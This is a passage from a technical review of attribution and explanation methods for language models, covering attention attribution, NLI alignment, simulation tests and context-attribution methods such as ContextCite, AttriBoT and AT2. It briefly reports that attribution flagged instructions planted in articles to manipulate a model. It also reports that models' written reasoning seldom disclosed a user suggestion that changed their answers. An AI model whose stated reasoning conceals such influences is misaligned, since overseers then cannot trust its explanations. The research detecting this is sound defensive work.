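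- **Adversarial SQuAD**, an existing dataset that adds misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. Ye and colleagues kept the 276 examples with more than three valid attacks, 1,506 texts in all. Their model's F1 was 92.2 on ordinary SQuAD and 68.0 on the adversarial version.

One bridge question is about what government position a certain woman held. LATATTR's strongest link was between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador", which suggested that the model was not using the part of the question that identified the woman. Adding a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state changed the model's answer to "United States secretary", as expected from this explanation.

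The relevant words differ between the sets. For the comparisons, they are the swapped words. For bridge questions, the measure is the main part's share of the question's total importance, and a high share predicts that the model will be fooled. For SQuAD, the measure is the importance of the names and numbers in the question. This assumes that a model using "Florida" and "Super Bowl 50" won't be fooled by a sentence about another stadium.

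### Why score pairs of words?

A model might be given the premise "The president advised the doctor" and the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president". A heat map that marks all four nouns would be equally consistent with a model that matches "president" with "president" and one that matches "president" with "doctor" because each gives the advice. The first model would probably wrongly predict entailment, while the second could detect that the advisers are different people. Scores on pairs of words can distinguish these models, unlike scores on single words. The same problem arises in reading comprehension.

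Archipelago, one of the pair methods in the comparison, looks for effects that two words have only in combination. It masks all the other words and runs the model on what is left. For a long passage and a question, that is almost nothing, and Ye and colleagues point out that the result can be nonsensical.

Attention attribution (ATATTR) leaves the text alone and changes the attention weights inside the model. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, introduced it for BERT. If a(i, j) is the weight that links words *i* and *j* in one attention head, and A stands for all the weights, the score is

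attribution(i, j) = a(i, j) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂a(i, j) dα

Here F is the model's output. The factor α scales the weights from zero to their actual values, and the integral averages the gradient over that range. In practice, Hao and colleagues average over 20 steps.

Suppose that the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as one weight grows from 0 to 0.2 and then stays at 1, and that the weight's actual value is 0.4. The gradient at 0.4 is zero, so a plain gradient would not show that the weight affects the output. Along the path from 0 to 0.4, the gradient is 5 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 2.5, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives a score of 1. A weight of 0.6 that has no effect on the output gets a score of zero, however large it looks on an attention map.

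This is the main difference from reading raw attention weights, which Jain and Wallace had criticized. In one MNLI contradiction, BERT's separator token received large attention weights but little attribution. The highest attribution scores went to links between "don't" in the first text and "I know" in the second. When Hao and colleagues removed attention heads from BERT, choosing them by attribution changed accuracy much more than choosing them by average attention weight.

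Hao and colleagues also used the scores from individual examples to predict the model's behavior on new inputs. For one contradiction, the links "floods–ice" and "Iowa–Florida" contributed most to the prediction. Inserting these four words into other sentence pairs reduced the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 3.0% on entailment pairs and from 82.0% to 34.8% on neutral pairs. But the insertions make the sentences unnatural, and these four words were among the most effective triggers found in 3,000 examples.

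LATATTR, the layer-wise version by Ye and colleagues, scales the attention weights of one layer at a time and lets the model calculate the others as usual. A link in layer 2 may matter mainly because it changes what layer 3 attends to. If the method sets the weights of all layers at once, layer 3's weights can't change in response, so the gradient misses this effect. (Hao and colleagues explain their integral for a single layer, while Ye and colleagues describe ATATTR as scaling every layer together.) Both ATATTR and LATATTR add up a pair's scores over all heads and layers. With 20 steps and 12 layers, LATATTR needs 240 gradient calculations instead of 20.

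Neither version fully avoids the out-of-distribution problem. Halfway along the path, the weights for each word add up to a half instead of one, which never happens when the model runs normally.

### Results on the three sets

The table gives the accuracy of the predictions and the AUC, both in percent. The AUC is the chance that a random example in which the hypothesis holds and a random example in which it doesn't are ranked in the correct order, so guessing gives an AUC of 50. "Confidence" uses only the model's probability for its original answer.

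| Method | Yes-or-no: accuracy | AUC | Bridge: accuracy | AUC | SQuAD: accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | 52.0 | – | 56.0 | – | 52.1 | – |
| Confidence | 64.0 | 49.8 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 75.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
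| DiffMask | 66.0 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| Archipelago | 56.0 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| ATATTR | 66.0 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| LATATTR | 84.0 | 87.9 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

LATATTR is clearly ahead only on the yes-or-no questions. On bridge questions it got one more example right than SHAP, and on SQuAD it did about as well as ATATTR. LIME and SHAP beat the confidence baseline on all three sets, so explanations made by deleting words can help predict the effects of natural edits. The comparison did not include leave-one-out or raw attention weights.

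DiffMask trains a small network to recognize words that can be masked without changing the model's distribution over answers very much, so it learns which words to keep rather than how to rank them. Ye and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the high scores it gives many words at once.

Ye and colleagues' results support the claim that scaling attention layer by layer gives better total scores for words than the other methods do, at least for one kind of question. The results don't quite show, as Ye and colleagues conclude, that scores on pairs suit reading comprehension better than scores on single words. Archipelago also scores pairs, and it came last or second to last on every set. On the yes-or-no questions, ATATTR did worse than LIME. The third step of the procedure also adds up all the pairs that contain a relevant word, which turns the pair scores back into totals for words.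 A method could therefore link "documentary" to the wrong word in the question and still get a perfect score.

### How much can 50 examples show?

Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same examples they tested it on, which can inflate the accuracy. For example, the confidence baseline has an AUC of 49.8 on the yes-or-no questions, so it ranks the examples no better than chance. With the best threshold, it still got 32 of 50 examples right, compared with 26 for always predicting the more common outcome.

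LATATTR's lead over LIME on these questions is also six examples, 42 to 36. Its AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold. LATATTR's AUC is almost 13 points higher than the next method's, and Ye and colleagues report that its lead over every other method on this set is statistically significant.

Separate thresholds are hard to avoid because the methods' scores are on different scales. But someone looking at a single heat map has no threshold, and setting one requires a collection of edited examples on which the model has already run. The accuracies therefore measure how much can be learned from an explanation after calibration, which is more than a reader would learn from the explanation alone.

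The tests are also too weak to establish the hypotheses. On the yes-or-no questions, Ye and colleagues count the model as comparing the two properties if its answer changes on any edited version. A model that checked only whether the first film was a documentary would pass. Ye and colleagues defend this simple rule by noting that the relevant words usually either mattered or didn't, with few intermediate cases.

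The choice of edits determines which flaws the test can find. When Ye and colleagues changed the order of the paragraphs, the model's answers often changed, perhaps because it had learned that the answer tends to come early. None of the methods can show this effect of position, because they score only words. A researcher who tested only word swaps would have missed the problem.

Some of the edits are not very realistic either. Ye and colleagues admit that a romance about smoking is an unlikely film. In one sentence they added, the basketball player Michael Jordan wins a vote by IFFHS, a football organization. Such sentences are at least grammatical and complete.

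### Alignments that are enough for an NLI prediction

*Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed AREC, which looks for a few word pairs that are enough to preserve an NLI model's prediction. It leaves the words in place and masks the attention links between premise and hypothesis. For the premise "Passengers in a rusty yellow car driving down the street" and the hypothesis "People walk through a store", it kept three alignments: "People" with "Passengers", "walk through" with "car driving", and "store" with "street".

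AREC chooses the set of links to keep by minimizing a weighted sum of three terms:

- the distance between the model's raw label scores with and without the mask, so that the prediction stays the same
- the number of word pairs kept, so that the explanation is short
- the number of two-by-two blocks in the alignment matrix with exactly three pairs kept, so that the explanation aligns whole phrases

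The third term adds no penalty if all four pairs between "walk through" and "car driving" are kept, but it adds one if a pair is dropped. A premise of 15 words and a hypothesis of 8 have 2¹²⁰ possible sets of links, which is too many to try one by one. AREC therefore lets each link be partly open during the search and uses gradient descent.

Jiang and colleagues compared AREC with other ways of scoring the links, on the decomposable attention model, ESIM and BERT. They kept the highest-ranked links, masked the rest and measured how much the model's label scores changed, so lower values are better. The last two columns show the share of links needed to stay close to BERT's original scores, and two annotators' readability ratings for the explanations, on a scale of 1 to 5.

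| Method (SNLI) | Decomposable | ESIM | BERT | Links kept, BERT | Readability, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 27.9% | 2.19 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 45.5% | 2.47 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 39.7% | 2.42 |
| Gradient | 1.42 | 2.84 | 1.77 | 75.6% | 1.31 |
| DiffMask | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 14.4% | 3.08 |
| AREC | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 6.1% | 3.98 |

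Raw attention weights do surprisingly well on this test. Across nine combinations of three datasets and three models, AREC scored best in five and attention weights in the other four. LIME and leave-one-out scored well below both. This is almost the reverse of ERASER's ranking, probably because ERASER deletes words while this test masks attention links. A link with a tiny weight can't matter much to a computation that uses the link only through its weight.

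Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AREC has its own advantage, because it directly optimizes most of what the test measures. The masking for BERT is also incomplete, because it covers only links between premise words and hypothesis words. Information can still pass between the sentences through the special tokens that attend to both.

DiffMask kept few links, but it changed the label scores much more than AREC did, especially on datasets it hadn't trained on. Jiang and colleagues argue that an explainer trained on a whole dataset learns the dataset's biases as well as the model's behavior.

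The best evidence for AREC comes from using its findings to repair the models. All three models do badly on HANS, whose hypotheses reuse words from their premises, as in the pair about the president and the doctor. AREC showed that the models link identical words regardless of their roles. If this causes the errors, blocking those links should fix them. Jiang and colleagues used a separate program to label who does what in each sentence, then allowed only links between identical verbs and between phrases with the same role.

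Without retraining, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs of this type rose from 43.0% to 96.3%. ESIM's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 99.1%, and that of the decomposable model, which does not use word order, rose from 2.7% to 88.2%. Accuracy on entailed pairs of the same type fell by only 3 to 6 points.

The same rule worked across a category of examples, whereas in NLIZE an expert repaired only the single pair with two "greens" by hand. On another category, in which the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, accuracy stayed below 6% for all three models. Jiang and colleagues suspect that those errors depend on words, such as prepositions, that alignment can't handle.

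### Groups of words

In *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021) sort words into groups to avoid scoring every pair of words. In one example, "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" contradicts "a man playing banjo on the floor". A method that scored words separately ranked "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a" highest. Their method, GMASK, put "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" into important groups and "man" and "a" into unimportant ones.

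GMASK learns two things for each sentence pair: the probability φ that a word belongs to each group, and the importance ψ of each group. It repeatedly draws one group at random, keeps only that group's words and checks whether the prediction survives. Extra terms in the loss spread each sentence's words evenly over the groups, so that a group contains words from both sentences, and concentrate the importance on few groups. A word's final score is

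θ = Σ φ(group) · ψ(group)

If a word has an 80% chance of being in a group of importance 0.7 and a 20% chance of being in one of importance 0.3, its score is 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.62. To save time, a simpler method first selects the ten most promising words, and GMASK runs only on those.

Chen and colleagues tested the ranking on e-SNLI by removing words in order of importance. Removing up to ten of the top words lowered BERT's probability for its original label by an average of 0.319 with GMASK's ranking and 0.221 with LIME's. For the decomposable model, the drops were 0.361 and 0.286. The best competing methods came within 0.01 of GMASK on both models. GMASK had a larger lead on a second measure, the gap between the results of removing the least important words first and removing the most important words first. On this measure, GMASK scored 0.576 for BERT and LIME scored 0.188.

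Both measures rely on deletion, and GMASK trains on texts with most words missing, so it benefits from the same circularity as other masking methods. Its final scores are also for single words, so a reader sees that "guitar" and "banjo" matter but has to look at the group probabilities to find out whether they matter together.

### Larger tests with language models

Researchers have since run tests of this kind on general language models, often using another language model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a second question about the same passage instead of editing the passage, with 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. They asked GPT-5-mini to predict how a smaller model would answer the second question, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to the first.

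For Llama 3 8B, stating the sentence that a Shapley-based perturbation method found most important raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 percentage points. Stating a random sentence raised it by 4.5 points, and stating the most important word lowered it by 0.3 points. The model's step-by-step reasoning helped most, adding 24.0 points, while a justification written after the answer added 3.2 points.

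These gains are hard to interpret because the prompts didn't include the passage. A sentence from the passage can therefore help GPT-5-mini answer the second question, whether or not the smaller model relied on that sentence. Llama's written reasoning also improved predictions about two other models, by 18.2 points on average, so most of its value came from information about the passage and the task. With DeepSeek-R1 making the predictions, the gain from the important sentence shrank to 3.9 points.

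*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a related pitfall. For example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader can't predict the model's answer from that explanation without knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. To stay closer to the original input, the paper takes its test cases from real datasets and picks examples that differ in only a few recorded features.

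*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problems of small sets and hand-picked hypotheses. Its system looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses to real user prompts, and an AI agent then tests possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30.

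The resulting test for Gemma has 1,294 claims that an edit would change how often a behavior occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgment. The false claims involve edits that the agent had considered promising, which makes them harder to dismiss.

Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor the original conversation and, in some runs, one of three tools that describe the model's internal activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but only 0.6% of one tool's descriptions connected the two as cause and effect.

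The study excluded every tool that changes the prompt or the activations, because such a tool could come close to running the edit. That rule would also exclude LIME and leave-one-out. Karvonen and colleagues accept that anyone who can run the model and has thought of an edit can try it instead of predicting the result. For the two documentaries, that takes three runs, while LIME needs thousands to explain the original answer. Predicting the result is therefore useful mainly for checking explanations that people want to use where no clean edit exists.

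### Edits that change the reasoning

Reasoning models complicate these tests because they write long texts before answering, and the wording varies between runs. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this variation by feeding the model the same response after two different prompts. They then compare the probabilities it gives to each next word, and any difference must come from the prompt.

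Im and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, they added that the user thought so. This lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. In 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion, a keyword search found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that mentioned it. The search may have missed some, but reading the models' reasoning would clearly not have been enough to detect the influence.

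To find which positions in the prompt carry the suggestion's influence, they trained a small network to imitate the effect of adding or removing the suggestion, then looked at which positions it needed to change. Many were at the final question or at line breaks, indentation and punctuation. They checked this on the original model by copying its activations at those positions from one prompt condition to the other. This removed 16.2% of the difference in next-word probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, much more than copying activations at the same number of random positions did.

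More than 80% of the difference remained, so most of the influence took other routes through the model or depended on more than these positions. Even so, an explanation that highlights a line break could be right, so judging heat maps by whether they highlight sensible words can mislead. Ye and colleagues predict the effect of an edit from the original text alone, whereas Im and colleagues need both prompts and explain a difference they have already measured. They have done this for only one kind of suggestion.

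## Removing passages from the context of large language models

When a large language model answers from documents in its prompt, perturbation methods usually remove whole sentences or passages instead of single words, then measure how much less likely the model's original response becomes. Researchers call this context attribution. Raw attention weights predict the effects of these removals well for some models and badly for others. But a method that learns from past removals which attention heads best predict these effects does about as well as one that makes dozens of new removals for every response.

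### Scoring a sentence against a response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products quickly become tiny, and most methods therefore use the logarithm. The leave-one-out score of sentence *i* is

score(i) = log p(response | all sentences) − log p(response | all sentences except i)

A score of 2.3 means that the response is ten times less likely without the sentence. For each removal, the model only computes the probability of the response it has already written, which is faster than writing a new one because it can process all the tokens at once.

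As with answer spans, the score depends on the answer's exact wording, so a sentence can score high just because removing it makes the model phrase the same answer differently.

Removing a sentence usually leaves readable text, which avoids much of the trouble with broken inputs, but it can change what the other sentences mean. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text whose three sentences say that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the second sentence is removed, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

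They also distinguish passages that cause a statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the context supports the statement, but removing the misread sentence would still make the statement less likely. A passage can also support a statement that the model would have made from memory anyway, in which case the passage's score is close to zero.

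### Fitting a sparse model to random removals

ContextCite scores the sentences of a context as follows:

1. Keep each sentence with a probability of 1/2 and remove the rest.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original response, or of one statement in it, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.
3. Do this for at least 32 random selections.
4. Fit a linear model to the results. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

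The fit minimizes

½ · average of (y − b − Σ wᵢzᵢ)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

where *y* is the converted probability, zᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not, and λ is 0.01. The last term sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Without it, 32 results could not determine the scores of the 98 sentences in one of the examples. The method relies on most statements depending on only a few sentences. If *k* of *d* sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k · log d, so going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles it.

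For example, Llama 3 70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, the one about his work with King Crimson 5.17, and the one naming him as the album's artist 4.88. If the linear model is right, removing the sentence with the release date divides the odds of the statement by about 2,900.

ContextCite is close to LIME, but it weights all samples equally, including those with half the context missing. It can therefore give credit to both copies of a repeated fact, which leave-one-out can't. But each additional copy halves the score, because half as many samples lack all the other copies. With five copies, only 1 in 32 samples lacks the fact entirely, and there is a 36% chance that none of the 32 samples does, in which case all five copies would score about zero.

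Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on a few removals that were not used to fit it. If five sentences state the same fact, a small check could also miss the problem, because most of the removals would leave at least one of those sentences in the context.

### How ContextCite compares with attention

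Two tests measure the quality of the scores. The top-*k* drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the *k* highest-scoring sentences. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results on new random selections of sentences, where each prediction is the sum of the scores of the sentences that remain. If the predictions for three selections are 5, 3 and 1 and the actual probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.5.

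Cohen-Wang and colleagues used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. The datasets were HotpotQA, whose contexts average 42 sentences; TyDi QA, whose contexts are whole Wikipedia articles averaging 166 sentences; and a set of news articles to summarize.

| Method | Extra computation for an average TyDi QA article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 runs | Matched or beat the other methods for both language models |
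| Leave-one-out | 166 runs | Best possible when removing one sentence, otherwise no better than ContextCite |
| Attention, averaged over all heads | Almost none | Close to ContextCite for Llama 3 8B, poor for Phi-3-mini |
| Gradients | One backward pass | No better than ContextCite |

ContextCite has an advantage on the correlation test because it fits its scores to the same kind of random removals that the test uses. That advantage can't explain why attention did so much better for Llama 3 8B than for Phi-3-mini. A user who had tested attention only on Llama 3 8B would have had no reason to expect it to fail on Phi-3-mini.

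How ContextCite weights its samples also matters. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear model with different weights, but ContextCite found more influential sentences, especially when both had only a few runs. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words instead of sentences, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its predictions correlated less well with the actual results. They suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

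Attribution can also reveal text that someone has planted to manipulate the model. In tests with instructions hidden in articles, the planted text got the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one exception, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and the highest score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text.

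### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out runs the model once for every sentence, each time on almost the whole context, so doubling the context's length roughly quadruples the computation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to reduce this.

The simplest speedup is caching. Later text doesn't affect the computation for earlier text, so removing sentence 60 leaves the results for sentences 1 to 59 unchanged, and the model can reuse them. This should halve the work in theory, and it made attribution about 1.6 times as fast in practice.

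Hierarchical attribution first removes whole paragraphs, then removes individual sentences only from the highest-scoring paragraphs. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, plain leave-one-out takes 50 model runs on nearly the full text. If the hierarchical method keeps the top two paragraphs, it takes ten such runs to score the paragraphs and ten more on a much shorter text to score the sentences.

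Using a small "proxy" model from the same family saves the most computation. The large model generates the response, and the small one calculates how much less likely that response becomes when each sentence is removed from the context in turn.

The table gives the theoretical savings for Llama 3.1 70B and the correlations that Liu and colleagues measured on HotpotQA.

| Shortcut | Times cheaper in theory | Correlation |
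|---|---|---|
| Caching | 2 | Same scores apart from rounding |
| Paragraphs first | Up to about the number of sentences per paragraph | 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| Proxy with 8 billion parameters | 9 | 0.94 with the large model's scores |
| Proxy with 1 billion parameters | 70 | 0.88 with the large model's scores |

Together, the shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times as fast, so that it runs 30 times faster than generating the response. A slower option uses the small model only to select candidates, which the large model then scores. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of the sentences that the large model scored unusually high.

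Liu and colleagues compared AttriBoT with summed attention weights, gradients and ContextCite on SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They tested whether each method ranked the sentences or paragraphs with unusually high leave-one-out scores at the top. AttriBoT gave the best accuracy for the compute it used on all three datasets, and could match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute.

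This comparison uses leave-one-out as the ground truth, so giving credit to a repeated fact counts as an error. If the two copies are in different paragraphs, AttriBoT's hierarchy will probably discard both, which improves its score. The comparison therefore shows that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with little compute, not that it explains responses better than ContextCite does.

The small proxy model can also score a passage too highly, because it may need the passage for a fact that the large model remembers from training. The high correlations suggest that this is not a major problem on HotpotQA, but it could be on questions about well-known facts.

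Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with the sentences that people marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. In this comparison, a 300-fold speedup lowered mean average precision by only 10%.

### Estimating all the scores from a limited number of calls

AttriBoT's shortcuts rely on correlations that may not hold for other models or documents. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead prove how accurate their estimates of all the leave-one-out values are if the model meets a condition called stability.

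Their algorithm removes parts of the prompt gradually. Let wᵢ be 0 when part *i* is fully present and 1 when it is gone. In between, the model multiplies its attention to that part by 1 − wᵢ and rescales the weights. The output, such as the log-probability of the response, is then a smooth function with a Taylor series:

φ(w) = φ(0) + Σ Tᵢwᵢ + Σ Tᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + Σ Tᵢⱼₖwᵢwⱼwₖ + …

Removing only part *i* sets wᵢ to 1 and every other *w* to 0, which leaves

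φ(0) + Tᵢ + Tᵢᵢ + Tᵢᵢᵢ + …

One backward pass gives Tᵢ for every part. A plain gradient method ignores the remaining terms, which matter if the output doesn't change in proportion to wᵢ. Computing all the Tᵢⱼ to find the Tᵢᵢ would take too long for a long prompt.

The algorithm avoids this by drawing a random complex number gⱼ for each part and measuring how the gradient changes in the direction given by these numbers. For each part *i*, this gives the sum of Tᵢⱼgⱼ over all *j*. Multiplying the sum by the conjugate of gᵢ leaves Tᵢᵢ on average, because the products for different parts average to zero. Higher terms work similarly. The algorithm discards the most extreme estimates and averages the rest. It then gets exact values for the parts with the noisiest estimates by actually removing them.

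Stability keeps this noise small. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of all squared coefficients of degree *r*. The condition is

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

where α(B) must not grow with the length of the prompt. In plain terms, the coefficients of each degree must be small in total and must shrink quickly as the degree rises, however many parts the prompt has. The error bound uses B = 4, which limits the second-degree coefficients to α(4)/16 and the third-degree ones to α(4)/64.

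Repeated facts make α(4) larger. The smooth function 0.9 − 0.8w₁w₂ matches the repeating contract and requires α(4) to be at least 9. The guaranteed error is ε · α(4), so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.01.

For a 99% chance of success, the number of calls is of the order

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or the number of parts, if that is smaller. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 increases this expression about twelvefold. Adapting an earlier algorithm, which estimates the effects of removing training data, would take calls on the order of log(n)/ε² for *n* parts, up to smaller factors.

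The expression leaves out a constant factor, which is large in the proof. With the proof's settings, an ε of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure require more than 110,000 calls, most of which take more compute than an ordinary run. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to save calls only for prompts with more parts than that, although it may work with far fewer calls in practice.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order on the number of calls. It holds even for simple quadratic functions and applies to any algorithm that learns about the model only through calls that return its output, its gradient and the gradient's derivatives in a chosen direction. An algorithm that uses the model's internal structure in other ways might need fewer calls.

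Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B. The prompt contained 12 short news items, including one about a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, and a question about that color. The item with the answer had the largest gradient, so they removed it directly and estimated the other 11 values from eight random directions. They repeated this 128 times.

The size of the coefficients fell over the four degrees that Liaw and colleagues measured, which is consistent with stability. The estimates also varied less than those from the adapted earlier algorithm with the same number of directions. But the item with the answer stayed in the prompt for these measurements, so they don't show whether the condition holds when the most important passage can be removed too. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing each of the 12 items in turn may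 be faster. They did not compare the method with attention weights.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

AT2 reduces the number of model runs in a different way, by scoring passages with a weighted sum of attention heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head in Phi-3.5-mini gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the response. Two other heads gave high weights to apparently unrelated words, and averaging over all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

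To set a coefficient for each head, AT2 makes 32 random removals for each of 2,000 training examples. It starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as plain averaging, and then adjusts them so that the resulting scores correlate as well as possible with the measured effects of the removals.

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite would use the same amount to explain 2,000 responses at 32 runs each, so AT2 needs less compute overall for anyone who wants to explain more than about 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 scores a new response in less than half the time of a single run, even if it has to recompute the attention weights.

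Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on question answering and summarization with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using the same two tests as for ContextCite. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It did about as well as a separate linear model for each response, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly. Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself.

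In another test, the model answered HotpotQA questions again using only the highest-scoring passages. Its answers improved more when AT2 scored the passages than when average attention or a linear model fitted to 32 removals did.

These results make attention and perturbation look less like rival explanations, because AT2 combines them. AT2 requires new removals for each model because the useful attention heads differ. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama 3.1 8B they were spread more evenly. AT2 is accurate only in the sense that it predicts the effects of other removals.

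Like SE-NLI, AT2 learned from deletions and can be wrong about an unusual response. But checking takes only one run of the model, with the five highest-scoring passages removed together.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. The method uses each head's average attention to a region of the image to predict the effect of blocking attention to that region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this gives 1,152 numbers per region. The predictor is trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which users often most want explained.

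### When the answer depends on earlier text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the prompt affects the answer partly through that reasoning. In an example from the ContextCite paper, the context gives a person's year of birth, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the year from the context makes the first sentence less likely but may have little effect on the second, because the model can still get the year from the first.

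One solution is to score the earlier text as well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to score both the reasoning and the context for a version of Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. AT2 again beat average attention and gradients. In this example, it could show that the age came from the sentence about 1990, but not that this sentence came from the context.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that traces influence on a response all the way back to the prompt. For each sentence of the response, an existing attribution method first scores the effect of every earlier sentence, including those in the prompt. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one for each response sentence.

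Suppose the sentence "He was born in 1990" gets 0.9 of its influence from the year of birth in the context and 0.1 from the article's date. The sentence "He is 34 years old" gets 0.8 from the first sentence and 0.2 directly from the date. The year of birth then contributes 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72 to the second sentence, and the date contributes 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28. If only direct influence counted, the year of birth would get zero.

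For longer responses, a matrix formula adds up all such paths:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here A contains the direct influences, A² those that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can only influence later ones.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods, two of which are shown below. Perturbation replaces one sentence at a time with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the fall in log-probability. The other method multiplies attention weights by integrated gradients. "Direct" scores ignore influence through earlier generated text.

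| Model and method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion test, direct | Deletion test, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, perturbation | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3 8B, attention × gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × gradients | 0.406 | 0.399 | 0.383 | 0.369 |

The coverage columns come from arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. If a problem has *n* relevant sentences, coverage is the share of those sentences that each get between 0.5/n and 1.5/n of the total score. Higher is better, but the measure has a serious flaw because scores that don't separate relevant from irrelevant sentences can still get perfect coverage. For example, if a problem has three relevant and three irrelevant sentences and all six get the same score, each relevant sentence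 gets exactly 0.5/3 of the total and counts as covered. A gain in coverage may therefore only mean that the scores are more evenly spread.

The deletion test is more convincing. It removes prompt sentences in order of importance and measures the area under the response's probability curve, so lower is better. The figures are for MorehopQA, whose questions require several steps. CAGE improved the result for every method, model and dataset.

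Perturbation did better than attention times gradients on this test, with or without CAGE. But the test replaces sentences with the same end-of-sequence tokens that the perturbation method uses, which gives that method an advantage. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with ContextCite or AT2.

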